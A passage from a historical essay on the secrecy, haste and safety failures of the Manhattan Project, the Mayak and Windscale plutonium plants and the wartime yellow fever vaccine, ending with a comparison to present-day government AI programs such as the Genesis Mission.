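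Groves thought the rule also made people work faster, by keeping them on their own tasks. Szilard told Congress after the war that the rule had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put together the facts showing that enough uranium-235 could be separated. Eighteen months is plausible, since Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had reached that conclusion in Britain early in 1940 and American leaders did not act on it until the autumn of 1941. But that delay came before Groves took over in September 1942. Ord blames much of it on Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, who filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists.

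The harm the rule did under Groves is harder to measure in months. It had kept workers at Oak Ridge from knowing about criticality. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, quit Los Alamos after a month, comparing the work to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back." James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the Chicago laboratory, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had needed to be unrelenting, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

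Oppenheimer obtained a looser rule inside Los Alamos, where anyone could read a document that would help their work. A weekly colloquium also let scientists discuss problems from across the laboratory. Groves objected, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The fence, censored mail and travel restrictions confined this open discussion to the laboratory. Groves still forbade discussion of the other sites' production schedules, which Los Alamos needed for its own planning.

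### What Congress knew

In December 1942 Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds under his own control. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that this also hid the rising cost. Bush had guessed $400 million, and the project eventually spent about five times that.

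By 1944 the Army needed too much money to avoid Congress altogether. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* counts eight legislators in all. The leaders promised to pass the appropriations without telling the other members what they were for. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation of war spending, had agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the plant at Hanford. He became president on April 12, 1945, and received his first full briefing on the bomb about two weeks later.

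A few members of Congress resisted. Albert Engel of Michigan, who had heard rumors of waste, threatened in February 1945 to challenge the project's funding. The War Department promised him a visit, and that May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back satisfied. A guided tour for five legislators was a weak check on a project that employed 125,000 people at its peak. The secrecy may also have added to the pressure to use the bomb. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

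### Germany learned little and the Soviet Union learned a great deal

The project's security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most resulted from carelessness. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

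The officers found no German or Japanese espionage. Wellerstein attributes little of this to their secrecy, because the Axis powers had almost no working intelligence network in the United States and missed several revealing leaks. The Soviet Union, an ally, had an excellent network. In September 1941 a British official sent Moscow a summary of Britain's research. By March 1943 Soviet physicists had learned from spies that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would make plutonium. In 1945 they received detailed descriptions of the implosion bomb. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet program one to two years. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

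Army and FBI agents caught people passing information from Berkeley and Chicago, but they learned of the spies at Los Alamos only after the war. In 1944 the project's own historians mistakenly wrote that quick action had kept any substantial information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

Stricter compartmentalization at Los Alamos would have limited what spies could learn from colleagues, but they could still have betrayed their own work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, both worked on implosion. David Greenglass, a machinist excluded from the colloquium, could still describe the explosive lenses he was helping to make. The freer discussion probably let Fuchs report on more than his own part, but without it the laboratory might not have solved implosion before the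 war ended.

Officials also accepted security risks when they needed someone badly enough, as with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, neither of whom was a spy. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943 despite his past communist associations, calling him "absolutely essential." Bush had earlier overruled the Navy when it refused to clear Compton, as Wellerstein shows in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

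### The race with Germany

In its review of February 1942, the German Army rejected graphite. It also handed the uranium program to a civilian ministry because, with the war going badly in Russia, it would support only work that promised results soon. The physicists went on with small reactor experiments, but Germany never began a full effort to build a bomb.

Ord puts American spending before September 1942 at $15 million, less than 1 percent of the total by August 1945. The United States spent nearly all the money, and took nearly all its hasty shortcuts, after Germany had dropped out. The fear of a German bomb had been reasonable in 1941, since German chemists had discovered fission and German troops held the world's main heavy water plant, in Norway. Knowing of the German decision might not have stopped the American project, because Germany could have reversed course, but it would have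 weakened the main argument for taking risks to save time.

The Allies made surprisingly little effort to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Early in 1944 American intelligence still suggested that Germany might be well advanced. In November a mission called Alsos, which followed the armies into Europe, found physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Few people learned of the discovery, and no one was assigned to ask whether the project should slow down. An official could fairly have wanted more evidence than one set of papers, and the war with Japan continued, but the project's leaders had already begun to assume that they would use the bomb whether or not an enemy had one.

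Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. In an account published in 1985, he wrote that he was shocked to hear Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Although he refuted the main charges, they let him go only if he did not tell his colleagues why. This kept his reasons from the scientists most likely to share his doubts.

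### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In October 1941 Roosevelt limited discussion of atomic policy to six people, and Bush told the scientists to leave the subject alone. By the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, and its staff had time to think about what would follow.

In June a committee there under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it against Japan. The Franck Report's main argument was that secrecy would not preserve the American lead, because Soviet scientists understood the basic physics and could repeat the work within a few years. The committee concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on a city would make other countries less willing to trust the United States. The Soviet test four years later bore out the committee's estimate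 of Soviet progress, but nobody can tell whether a demonstration would have produced an agreement.

A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration that month and could not think of one likely to end the war. A dud would have been embarrassing, and the Army had very few bombs. In July the laboratory's director polled 150 of his scientists. Only 15 percent favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, though some may have taken "military demonstration" to mean an attack on a real target.

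Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, and he and 69 others signed it. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, but Szilard sent it through Army channels, and Groves held it until August 1. When Szilard tried to publish it after Hiroshima, the Army classified it as secret.

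### The Smyth Report and the law of restricted data

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a detailed account of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk once they went home, and he wanted a clear boundary between what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The Smyth Report explained how the plants made uranium-235 and plutonium but left out implosion. Its first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning by xenon, which had stopped the Hanford reactor. Editors removed the sentence from the next version, and Soviet readers who compared the two realized that it was important.

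The boundary between secret and public knowledge was hard to maintain. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how William Stephens and eight other young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who objected to secrecy in science, set out that autumn to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. The War Department wanted them to stop, and their book did not appear until 1948.

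Congress first considered a War Department bill that would have let military officers help run atomic energy. Scientists lobbied against it, and in August 1946 Truman instead signed the Atomic Energy Act, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon. The act put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of the program and made the government the sole owner of fissile material.

Secrecy continued under civilian control. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the AEC chose to release it. An idea in these fields was secret from the moment someone had it, even if that person had never worked for the government. The Patent Office, by contrast, had reduced secrecy with its mass release the year before. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress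 was debating the act, and the final version allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to harm the country.

The act also cut off Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to share atomic information and in 1944 to continue after the war, but the agreements were secret, and most of the legislators who voted in 1946 had never heard of them. American officials had mislaid their copy of the 1944 agreement. The British had helped start the project but now could not get data from plants their own scientists had worked on. Fuchs, meanwhile, had given the Soviets much of the information that the law kept from the British. In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb alone, which led to the hurriedly built reactors at Windscale. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

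### Isotopes for hospitals

Radioactive isotopes were the first civilian product of the atomic program. Before the war, researchers had depended on a few cyclotrons, which made tiny amounts. A reactor can make isotopes cheaply by exposing ordinary materials to neutrons. On August 2, 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge supplied its first shipment, carbon-14 for a cancer hospital in St. Louis.

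Thousands more shipments followed. Doctors used radioactive iodine to diagnose and treat thyroid disease, and biologists used carbon-14 to trace how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. Isotopes spread quickly because hospitals could use them without knowing how a reactor worked. The AEC could keep its reactor designs secret and still point to a peaceful benefit.

### How a submarine shaped civilian power

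Nuclear electricity took longer, because reactor designs were secret and companies could not own the fuel. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, that governments contribute uranium to an international agency for civilian use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own reactors under license and see restricted data on nuclear power, and it allowed the government to help other countries build reactors. In 1955 scientists from East and West presented formerly secret reactor data at a conference in Geneva. This openness also helped India build a nuclear explosive, since it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water.

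By the time the 1954 act passed, the Navy had largely settled which kind of reactor American companies would build. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor program, needed a reactor small enough for a submarine. He chose a design in which ordinary water under high pressure cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for a reactor to run on natural uranium, but the wartime plants at Oak Ridge could supply enriched fuel.

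Rickover saved time by overlapping construction and testing, but he still had the reactor design tested before the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea. Shipbuilders began work on it in 1952, before the prototype reactor had run, while his engineers built that full-size prototype inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert. In June 1953 they ran the prototype at full power for about four days, long enough for a submarine to cross the Atlantic. *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

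In July 1953, soon after the prototype's long run, the AEC gave Rickover the job of building the first large American civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. He adapted a reactor design intended for an aircraft carrier, and the station began producing electricity in December 1957. Westinghouse had built both the prototype and the Shippingport reactor, so it could offer utilities a type that already worked. Gas-cooled and heavy water reactors had advantages, but no American company had comparable experience with them. Most of the world's power reactors still use ordinary water.

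Utilities increased the size of these reactors much faster than they gained experience with them. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, when no commercial reactor running in the United States produced as much as 300 megawatts. A larger core gives off more heat after shutdown, so its emergency cooling matters more. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. By then utilities had dozens of large plants on order.

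### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 act made the AEC responsible both for encouraging nuclear power and for keeping it safe. These duties conflicted within two years, when a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor called Fermi 1 between Detroit and Toledo. In June 1956 the AEC's safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission refused to publish their letter and issued a construction permit in August.

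Labor unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC because the builders would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it. Justice William Douglas objected that once the builders had invested millions, momentum would favor them over the public. Wartime managers who overlapped the stages of developing their plants had run the same risk. In October 1966, after Fermi 1 had received its operating license, a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The plate was part of a safety feature that the builders had added late.

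The AEC's position became harder to defend in 1972 and 1973, when some of its own experts testified at its hearings on emergency cooling that they doubted the agency's standards. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another agency took over the research and the weapons plants.

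## Mayak and Windscale: Soviet and British plutonium in a hurry

Stalin put the Soviet atomic program on an emergency footing in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He wanted to end the American monopoly before the United States could take advantage of it. Britain started its own program in January 1947, after American law had cut it off from the wartime partnership. British ministers doubted that the United States would always defend Britain, and expected little influence in Washington without a bomb. Both countries set deadlines as if a war might be close, although neither was at war.

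The Soviet plutonium works, now called Mayak, stood in a closed city in the Urals. Britain built its plant at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. Both had serious accidents in the autumn of 1957, less than two weeks apart.

### What the spies could not supply

Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the program, insisted that the first Soviet bomb copy the American plutonium bomb that Soviet spies had described. The Soviet reactors also followed Hanford's general pattern, according to von Hippel's *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium*. Copying spared Soviet managers much of the Americans' expensive search among rival methods.

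But Soviet engineers could not learn from a stolen description how Soviet aluminum would behave inside a Soviet reactor. In the first one, Reactor A, aluminum tubes ran vertically through a block of graphite that had to stay dry. Water flowed through the tubes to cool the canned uranium slugs inside. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, reports that the reactor first reached criticality on June 10, 1948, and its design power of 100 megawatts twelve days later. Designers had not finished their research by then, so the staff completed many of the experiments on the working reactor.

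The reactor had two accidents within weeks. After the second, managers broke their own safety rules by repairing it while it was running, because a shutdown might have delayed the bomb. One engineer recalled that they were getting plutonium "at any price" (Bochkareva, 2020, *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals*). Then the tubes began to corrode and leak. Each leak wet the graphite, and the reactor had to stop for up to ten hours while air dried the graphite out. By January 1949 leaks were so frequent that the managers shut the reactor down to replace every tube.

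### Sorting the fuel by hand

The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that the managers had two ways to empty the reactor. They could drop the slugs into the water basin below, as the designers had intended, and send them all to the chemical plant. This was fairly safe, but the fall would damage many cans, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Or workers could pull the slugs out from above, inspect them and put the sound ones back, but they would receive a large dose of radiation.

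The fuel seemed so precious because it was hard to replace. By Medvedev's figures, the reactor held up to 150 tonnes of uranium, while Soviet mines in Central Asia had yielded about 25 tonnes of metal in 1947 and perhaps twice that in 1948. A new load would have taken about three years of the mines' output, though captured German stocks and ore from eastern Europe would have shortened the wait.

Beria, two other officials and Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, chose to save the fuel. Workers took 39 days to remove 39,000 slugs, and the reactor restarted on March 26. Diakov estimates that it had made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948, more than twice what one bomb needed. The safer method might therefore have supplied the first bomb, though nobody could be sure how much plutonium the new chemical plant would recover. But that method would have left little fuel for making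 more.

Kurchatov joined in the sorting himself. The reactor's chief engineer, Efim Slavsky, wrote in his memoirs that all the men on the staff and thousands of prisoners took part. Bochkareva mentions only the staff. Medvedev is sure that the repair had more victims than the 1986 Chernobyl accident, though he says their number is unknown. Nobody can test his claim, because prisoners had no dosimeters to record their radiation exposure.

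### A limit that managers ignored

In August 1948 Soviet officials set a limit of 30 rem a year for plutonium workers. (For gamma rays, a rem is roughly equal to a roentgen.) This was about what the Manhattan Project's daily limit allowed over a working year. Bochkareva collects the doses that the staff at Mayak actually received:

| Plant | Period | Annual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 1949 | About 60 rem for a third of the staff, and over 150 for a fifth |
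| Chemical separation | 1950 | Average of 140 rem among 600 workers whom doctors followed |
| Chemical separation | 1951 | Average of 190 rem in the same group |
| Plutonium metal | Early years | Over 90 rem for more than 30 percent of the staff, and up to 300 for some |

Medvedev gives a lower average of 113 rem for the chemical plant in 1951. His figure may cover more of the staff. Both averages are several times the limit.

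Bochkareva attributes the designers' mistakes mainly to the newness of the work. That is fair for the corroding tubes, and for a separation process that chemists had developed on tiny samples and that failed on real solutions. But it does not explain why managers omitted the washrooms and post-shift radiation checkpoints that scientists had recommended. The managers cited pressure from above. Without these facilities, people worked in their own clothes and ate in a production building, where they swallowed radioactive dust with their food.

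Secrecy made the exposures harder to control. Some workers did not know where equipment was or what certain operations involved, so they could not react quickly when something went wrong. Doctors could not enter the main plants until the end of 1952, and workers' film badge readings stayed secret until about 1954.

The highest average doses in the table came after the first Soviet bomb test, on August 29, 1949. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl 2012) reports that Moscow responded to the test's success by demanding more bombs in less time, and that 17,245 workers received excessive doses between 1948 and 1958. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in more than 2,000 people at the chemical plant alone.

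Researchers have since followed more than 25,000 Mayak workers. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that their average external dose was higher than that of Japan's atomic bomb survivors. *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* reports that cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects, become more common as dose rises. Studies of these workers are now a main source of evidence about long exposure to plutonium, evidence that the people who set the early limits did not have.

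### Waste in the Techa River

Hanford kept its most radioactive liquid waste in tanks. From 1949 Mayak put much of its liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank and watered their animals. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total at 76 million cubic meters of waste containing 2.75 million curies. About 95 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, so nearly all of it came after the first Soviet bomb. Mayak then began sending waste to Lake Karachay, which had no outlet.

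Nobody told the villagers what was in the water. According to Russian official reports quoted by Medvedev, 28,000 people received high doses, up to 170 rem, and the government moved about 8,000 people from 21 settlements. Medvedev dates the move to 1955, several years after the worst releases. Doctors recorded 935 cases of radiation sickness along the river, but some of these diagnoses are doubtful because infection or poor food can also cause fatigue and low blood counts.

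Long-term studies give firmer evidence. In 2005, researchers who had followed nearly 30,000 riverside residents attributed about 2.5 percent of the group's deaths from solid cancers and about 63 percent of its deaths from leukemia to the radiation. The leukemia figure excludes one type that they did not expect radiation to cause. Strontium explains much of the difference. The body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone, where it irradiates the marrow that makes blood cells.

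### The explosion of 1957

By the mid-1950s Mayak was storing its most radioactive waste in buried steel tanks. The waste heated itself as it decayed, so the tanks needed constant cooling. One cooling system failed, and the staff had no working instruments to detect it. The water boiled away and left an explosive mixture of dry nitrate and acetate salts, which blew up on September 29, 1957.

A secret report made public in 1993 put the release at about 20 million curies, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. About nine-tenths of this fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the rest northeast. Naseer (2023), in *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster*, puts the affected area at 20,000 square kilometers and its population at 270,000, most of whom lived where contamination was light. The authorities moved about 1,000 people from the nearest villages within ten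 days. They eventually moved more than 10,000, but many had already eaten contaminated food for months.

A local newspaper explained the strange glow in the sky as the northern lights. The accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on Soviet maps, which left out Mayak's own city. In April 1958, a Copenhagen newspaper reported a catastrophic accident but got the cause wrong. American intelligence also learned that something had happened but did not make it public.

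Medvedev described the explosion in a British magazine in 1976. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish." Medvedev then found Soviet papers that described radioactive lakes, plants and animals but omitted the source of the contamination. He compared species, dates and quantities to work out roughly where the accident had happened and how large it was. He also wrote that hundreds had died, which no published medical records confirm. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989, so for three decades foreign engineers who stored similar waste could not learn from it.

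Officials also feared that prisoners who had helped build Mayak would talk about it after finishing their sentences, so they sent many to the remote mines of Kolyma instead of releasing them. I. P. Samokhvalov, arrested at 15 for "anti-Sovietism," had completed his five-year sentence when he went east under guard in a cattle wagon in 1949. Soldiers who had worked on the site made the same journey, some with wives and babies.

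### Windscale's air-cooled piles

British designers considered cooling their reactors with water, as at Hanford. But the power of such a reactor could rise dangerously if it lost its water, so it needed an isolated site, and Britain had few. The designers chose air-cooled reactors, which were also quicker to build. Fans blew air past finned aluminum cans of uranium in two graphite reactors, called piles, and straight out of chimneys about 400 feet high. Only the cans separated the uranium from the air, and both uranium and hot graphite can burn.

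Terence Price, a young physicist, calculated in 1947 what a fire in a pile might release. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him that two tons of air went up the chimney each second and said, "Can't filter that." Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Price took his worry to Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's atomic research center. Cockcroft came back from a visit to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. Construction was well under way by then, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sixty-two years on*, so engineers had to put the filters, which colleagues called "Cockcroft's follies," at the top of the chimneys instead of the base.

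The piles had a much smaller margin for error than the Hanford reactors, whose builders had added a third more fuel channels. Shortly before the first pile started in 1950, physicists found that it would absorb too many neutrons to run as planned, so workers had to trim aluminum from the cooling fins on about 70,000 fuel cans.

Graphite created another problem because it stored energy. Neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of place, and each displaced atom holds a little extra energy. In a hot reactor the atoms keep slipping back, but in a cooler one, such as a Windscale pile, the energy builds up and can come out suddenly as heat. British scientists had few of the American data on this stored energy, called Wigner energy, and learned how serious the problem was in 1952, when a shut-down pile grew hot by itself. From then on, operators periodically released the energy by reducing the flow of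 cooling air and running the pile at low power until the graphite was warm enough for the release to spread. They later did this less often, which let more energy accumulate.

Meanwhile the government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban such tests. The bomb program needed tritium as well as plutonium, so the operators loaded the piles with cartridges of a flammable lithium-magnesium alloy. To make more tritium, engineers later put more alloy in each cartridge and less protective metal around it.

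### Four days in October

On the evening of October 7, 1957, operators began heating Pile No. 1 to release its Wigner energy. The next morning some of their instruments showed the graphite cooling, so they thought the release was dying out and heated the pile again. Other parts of the graphite were still warming up. The pile had too few temperature sensors, and most were placed where it was hottest in normal running, not during a release. The physicist in charge had a memo of fewer than a hundred words for guidance.

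The second heating probably burst at least one can. The uranium inside reacted with air and gave off more heat, and the fire spread slowly for about two days. On October 10 temperatures rose and instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity. Operators blew more air through the pile to cool it, which fed the fire. That afternoon they opened a channel and saw glowing metal.

Workers in protective suits used steel rods to push fuel out of the channels around the fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, repeatedly climbed to the top of the pile to look inside, and judged that about 120 channels were burning. He had taken off his radiation badge so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the limit. Around dawn on October 11 the crew pumped in carbon dioxide, but it had little effect.

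Water was the last resort because it could produce an explosive gas on contact with burning metal and graphite. Tuohy had hoses placed about two feet above the fire and stayed in the building as the water began to flow. At first nothing changed. He then turned off the fans, and the fire died down. His crew kept the water running for another 30 hours.

Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, thought the most likely cause of the fire was a burst can of uranium, but he could not rule out a lithium cartridge. The historian Lorna Arnold, who later studied the accident, considered the cause still unproven. The hurry to build a hydrogen bomb may not have started the fire, but it put more flammable material in a pile that its operators could not properly monitor.

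### Filters and milk

By one common estimate, the filters caught perhaps 95 percent of the radioactive dust, so 20 times as much would have escaped without them. They stopped much less of the iodine, part of which was vapor. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, put the release of iodine-131 at 1,800 terabecquerels, or about 49,000 curies. Hanford had released 14 times as much in ordinary operation by the end of 1947, and no one had restricted milk there.

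Officials at Windscale acted within days. They had no agreed limit for iodine in milk, so they set one of 3,700 becquerels per liter to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligrays (about 20 rem). They banned milk from a coastal strip that eventually stretched about 20 kilometers southeast of the plant, and kept the ban there for about six weeks. Farmers poured some three million liters down drains. The Authority paid them about £60,000, and Batten (2011) calls this the first time a Western democracy had to calculate compensation for radiation damage from such an accident.

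McNally and colleagues report that the highest thyroid dose doctors measured in a child was 160 milligrays, although untested children may have received up to 360. Earlier researchers estimated that the ban, if everyone obeyed it, halved the total thyroid dose in the surrounding area. They expected about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, including eight near the plant. Newer risk figures would raise both numbers by a third.

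To look for these cancers, McNally and colleagues traced people born in the area between 1950 and 1958. Among 4,709 born in the more contaminated districts, five developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020. The rate in the least contaminated district would have produced about seven cases. This makes a large increase unlikely, but chance could easily hide a few extra cases, and the count leaves out the first 23 years after the fire.

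Estimates of deaths from all cancers reach about 100, far too few to detect in national records. The first official estimate was too low because it left out polonium-210, which the pile had been making for bomb triggers. Officials revised it in 1983, after an outside researcher pointed out the omission.

### The Penney report

Penney's committee began work on October 17. It interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and finished in ten days. Penney belonged to the Authority's board and used Windscale's plutonium in his bombs. The other members worked for the Authority or advised it. When a member of Parliament asked for an independent inquiry, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan responded by describing this committee, according to Hansard (1957).

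The committee was more critical than its membership might suggest. It concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, praised the response to the fire, and found serious faults in the Authority's equipment and organization. Macmillan privately admired the report's "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness," but hid it for that reason. He was close to restoring nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the report would destroy confidence in the British program. The Authority itself wanted to publish it in full.

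The government published a shorter account in November that blamed poor instruments and errors of judgment by staff. Macmillan told Parliament that the fire had begun during "a routine maintenance operation," as Hansard records, but it was only about the eighth such release and scientists still understood the process poorly. Without the full report, the operators could not show how little guidance they had received, and a newspaper named a man who had been absent throughout. The government published the full report 30 years later. Arnold concluded that the accident "had become inevitable" and that ministers had blamed the operators unfairly.

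### Speed, ignorance and the power to object

Ignorance explains the corroding tubes at Mayak and the first surprise from Wigner energy at Windscale. Longer testing would probably have revealed both problems, so speed was also partly responsible. American secrecy added to the British ignorance. But by 1957 Windscale's managers had known about the stored energy for five years and still had not installed enough sensors. Installing them would have meant taking the piles out of production.

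Speed directly caused the exposures during the 1949 repair, since the managers knew the danger and accepted it to save uranium. It explains the later harm less well, because Mayak discharged most of its waste into the Techa, and gave its chemical workers their highest doses, when the Soviet Union already had a bomb. Storing the waste and building washrooms would have reduced production somewhat. Nobody who wanted these measures could overrule Beria, and the villagers could not object to a danger that the state had hidden from them.

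British objectors did better when they had rank. Owen could dismiss Price but not Cockcroft, so the chimneys got filters even though many colleagues thought them a waste. Officials could ban the milk because they could announce the ban openly and pay the farmers. The pile operators lacked rank, both before the fire, when they needed better instruments, and afterward, when the prime minister blamed them.

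Both Windscale piles closed for good. The government set up a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to license reactors. Ronald Gausden, who had managed the piles at the time of the fire, joined it in 1960 and later became its head. At first, the inspectors had no power over the Authority's sites, including Windscale.

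## How far the precedents carry over to a government AI program

The Soviet and British governments owned their plutonium plants, hired the staff and set the deadlines. No government appears to run the development of the most capable AI models in this way. Private companies lead that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Officials have compared several AI programs and proposals to the Manhattan Project, but most would leave the companies in charge.

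### What governments have proposed and started

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, according to MeriTalk, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of mental work. The plan looked more like OSRD than like Groves's project. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, so the government would pay them to go faster without taking them over.

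President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The White House describes it in *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* as a science program that joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories. It is meant to apply AI to research on subjects such as fusion, new materials and particle physics. It does not direct the companies that build frontier models.

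In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) puts the federal commitment to the mission at more than $5 billion. NIST, the US standards agency, joined the mission in August (NIST, 2026). By 2025 large technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment, so $5 billion could not have bought control of frontier development even if the order had aimed at it.

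Most of the projects have about nine months to show results. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about one in ten to reach the next stage, and some scientists worry that this will favor quick, presentable work over long exploration. OSRD's contracts ran only six months, but it usually renewed them if the work was good.

One project has already received second-stage funding of $60 million over three years. In it, Idaho National Laboratory and its partners will use AI to help design, build and operate a nuclear reactor, and they hope to work at least twice as fast as usual. This is the part of Genesis most like Hanford and Windscale, because a design fault in a reactor can hurt people outside the program.

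China's AI Plus plan, which its State Council issued in August 2025, likewise concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and does not call for a state takeover of the companies building frontier models.

American intelligence agencies have gone further than either of these plans, mostly in secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This power lets a government block a model's release, but the company still decides what to build.

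### Counting the programs that failed

People remember the wartime crash programs largely because they worked, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often such programs succeed. Suppose governments start 20 crash programs and five succeed, a success rate of 25 percent. If historians write about four of the successes but only three of the 15 failures, their readers will see four successes in seven cases and estimate the rate at 57 percent.

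Ord points out that all five major powers in the war tried to develop an atomic bomb. Only the United States finished before the war ended. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet program had about 20 scientists when it restarted in 1943. None of the other four spent anything comparable to the United States, so one in five is not a fair estimate of a well-funded program's chances. Their failure to finish in time does suggest that having good scientists and knowing a weapon is possible were far from enough.

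A program can also reach its goal while doing great harm. In 1941 the US Army began vaccinating troops against yellow fever, and it widened the order after Pearl Harbor. The Rockefeller Foundation made the vaccine in New York from a weakened live virus and added human blood serum to keep the virus stable. Some of the serum donors carried hepatitis B.

Vaccinated soldiers began to develop jaundice in large numbers in the spring of 1942. About 50,000 fell ill, and roughly two in every thousand of them died. Researchers who tested veterans' blood in the 1980s confirmed that the cause was hepatitis B and estimated that the vaccine had infected about 330,000 people, most of whom never knew it.

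The foundation had received warnings. In 1937 two researchers in Britain, G. M. Findlay and F. O. MacCallum, reported jaundice in people who had received a similar vaccine months earlier. After outbreaks in Brazil in 1939 and 1940, the foundation's own staff there stopped adding human serum, but the New York laboratory kept using it. In April 1942 the Army withdrew the vaccine containing serum and switched to a serum-free version, which shows that a safer product was feasible.

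Hepatitis B takes two to five months to cause symptoms, and this delay made fast vaccination dangerous. If an army vaccinates 4,000 people a day and the illness takes 90 days to appear, it will have vaccinated 360,000 people before the first of them falls ill. Halving the pace would halve that number. A trial on a few hundred soldiers would have missed the problem unless doctors had watched them for several months.

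The program still succeeded by the usual measure, since the Army had no yellow fever outbreak. The weakened virus was sound, and doctors still use its descendants. Anyone judging the program by its main goal could easily overlook the hepatitis.

### Comparing AI with the bomb and with penicillin

The Manhattan Project is the usual comparison for AI, but penicillin is closer in several ways.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Penicillin, 1942 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
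|---|---|---|---|
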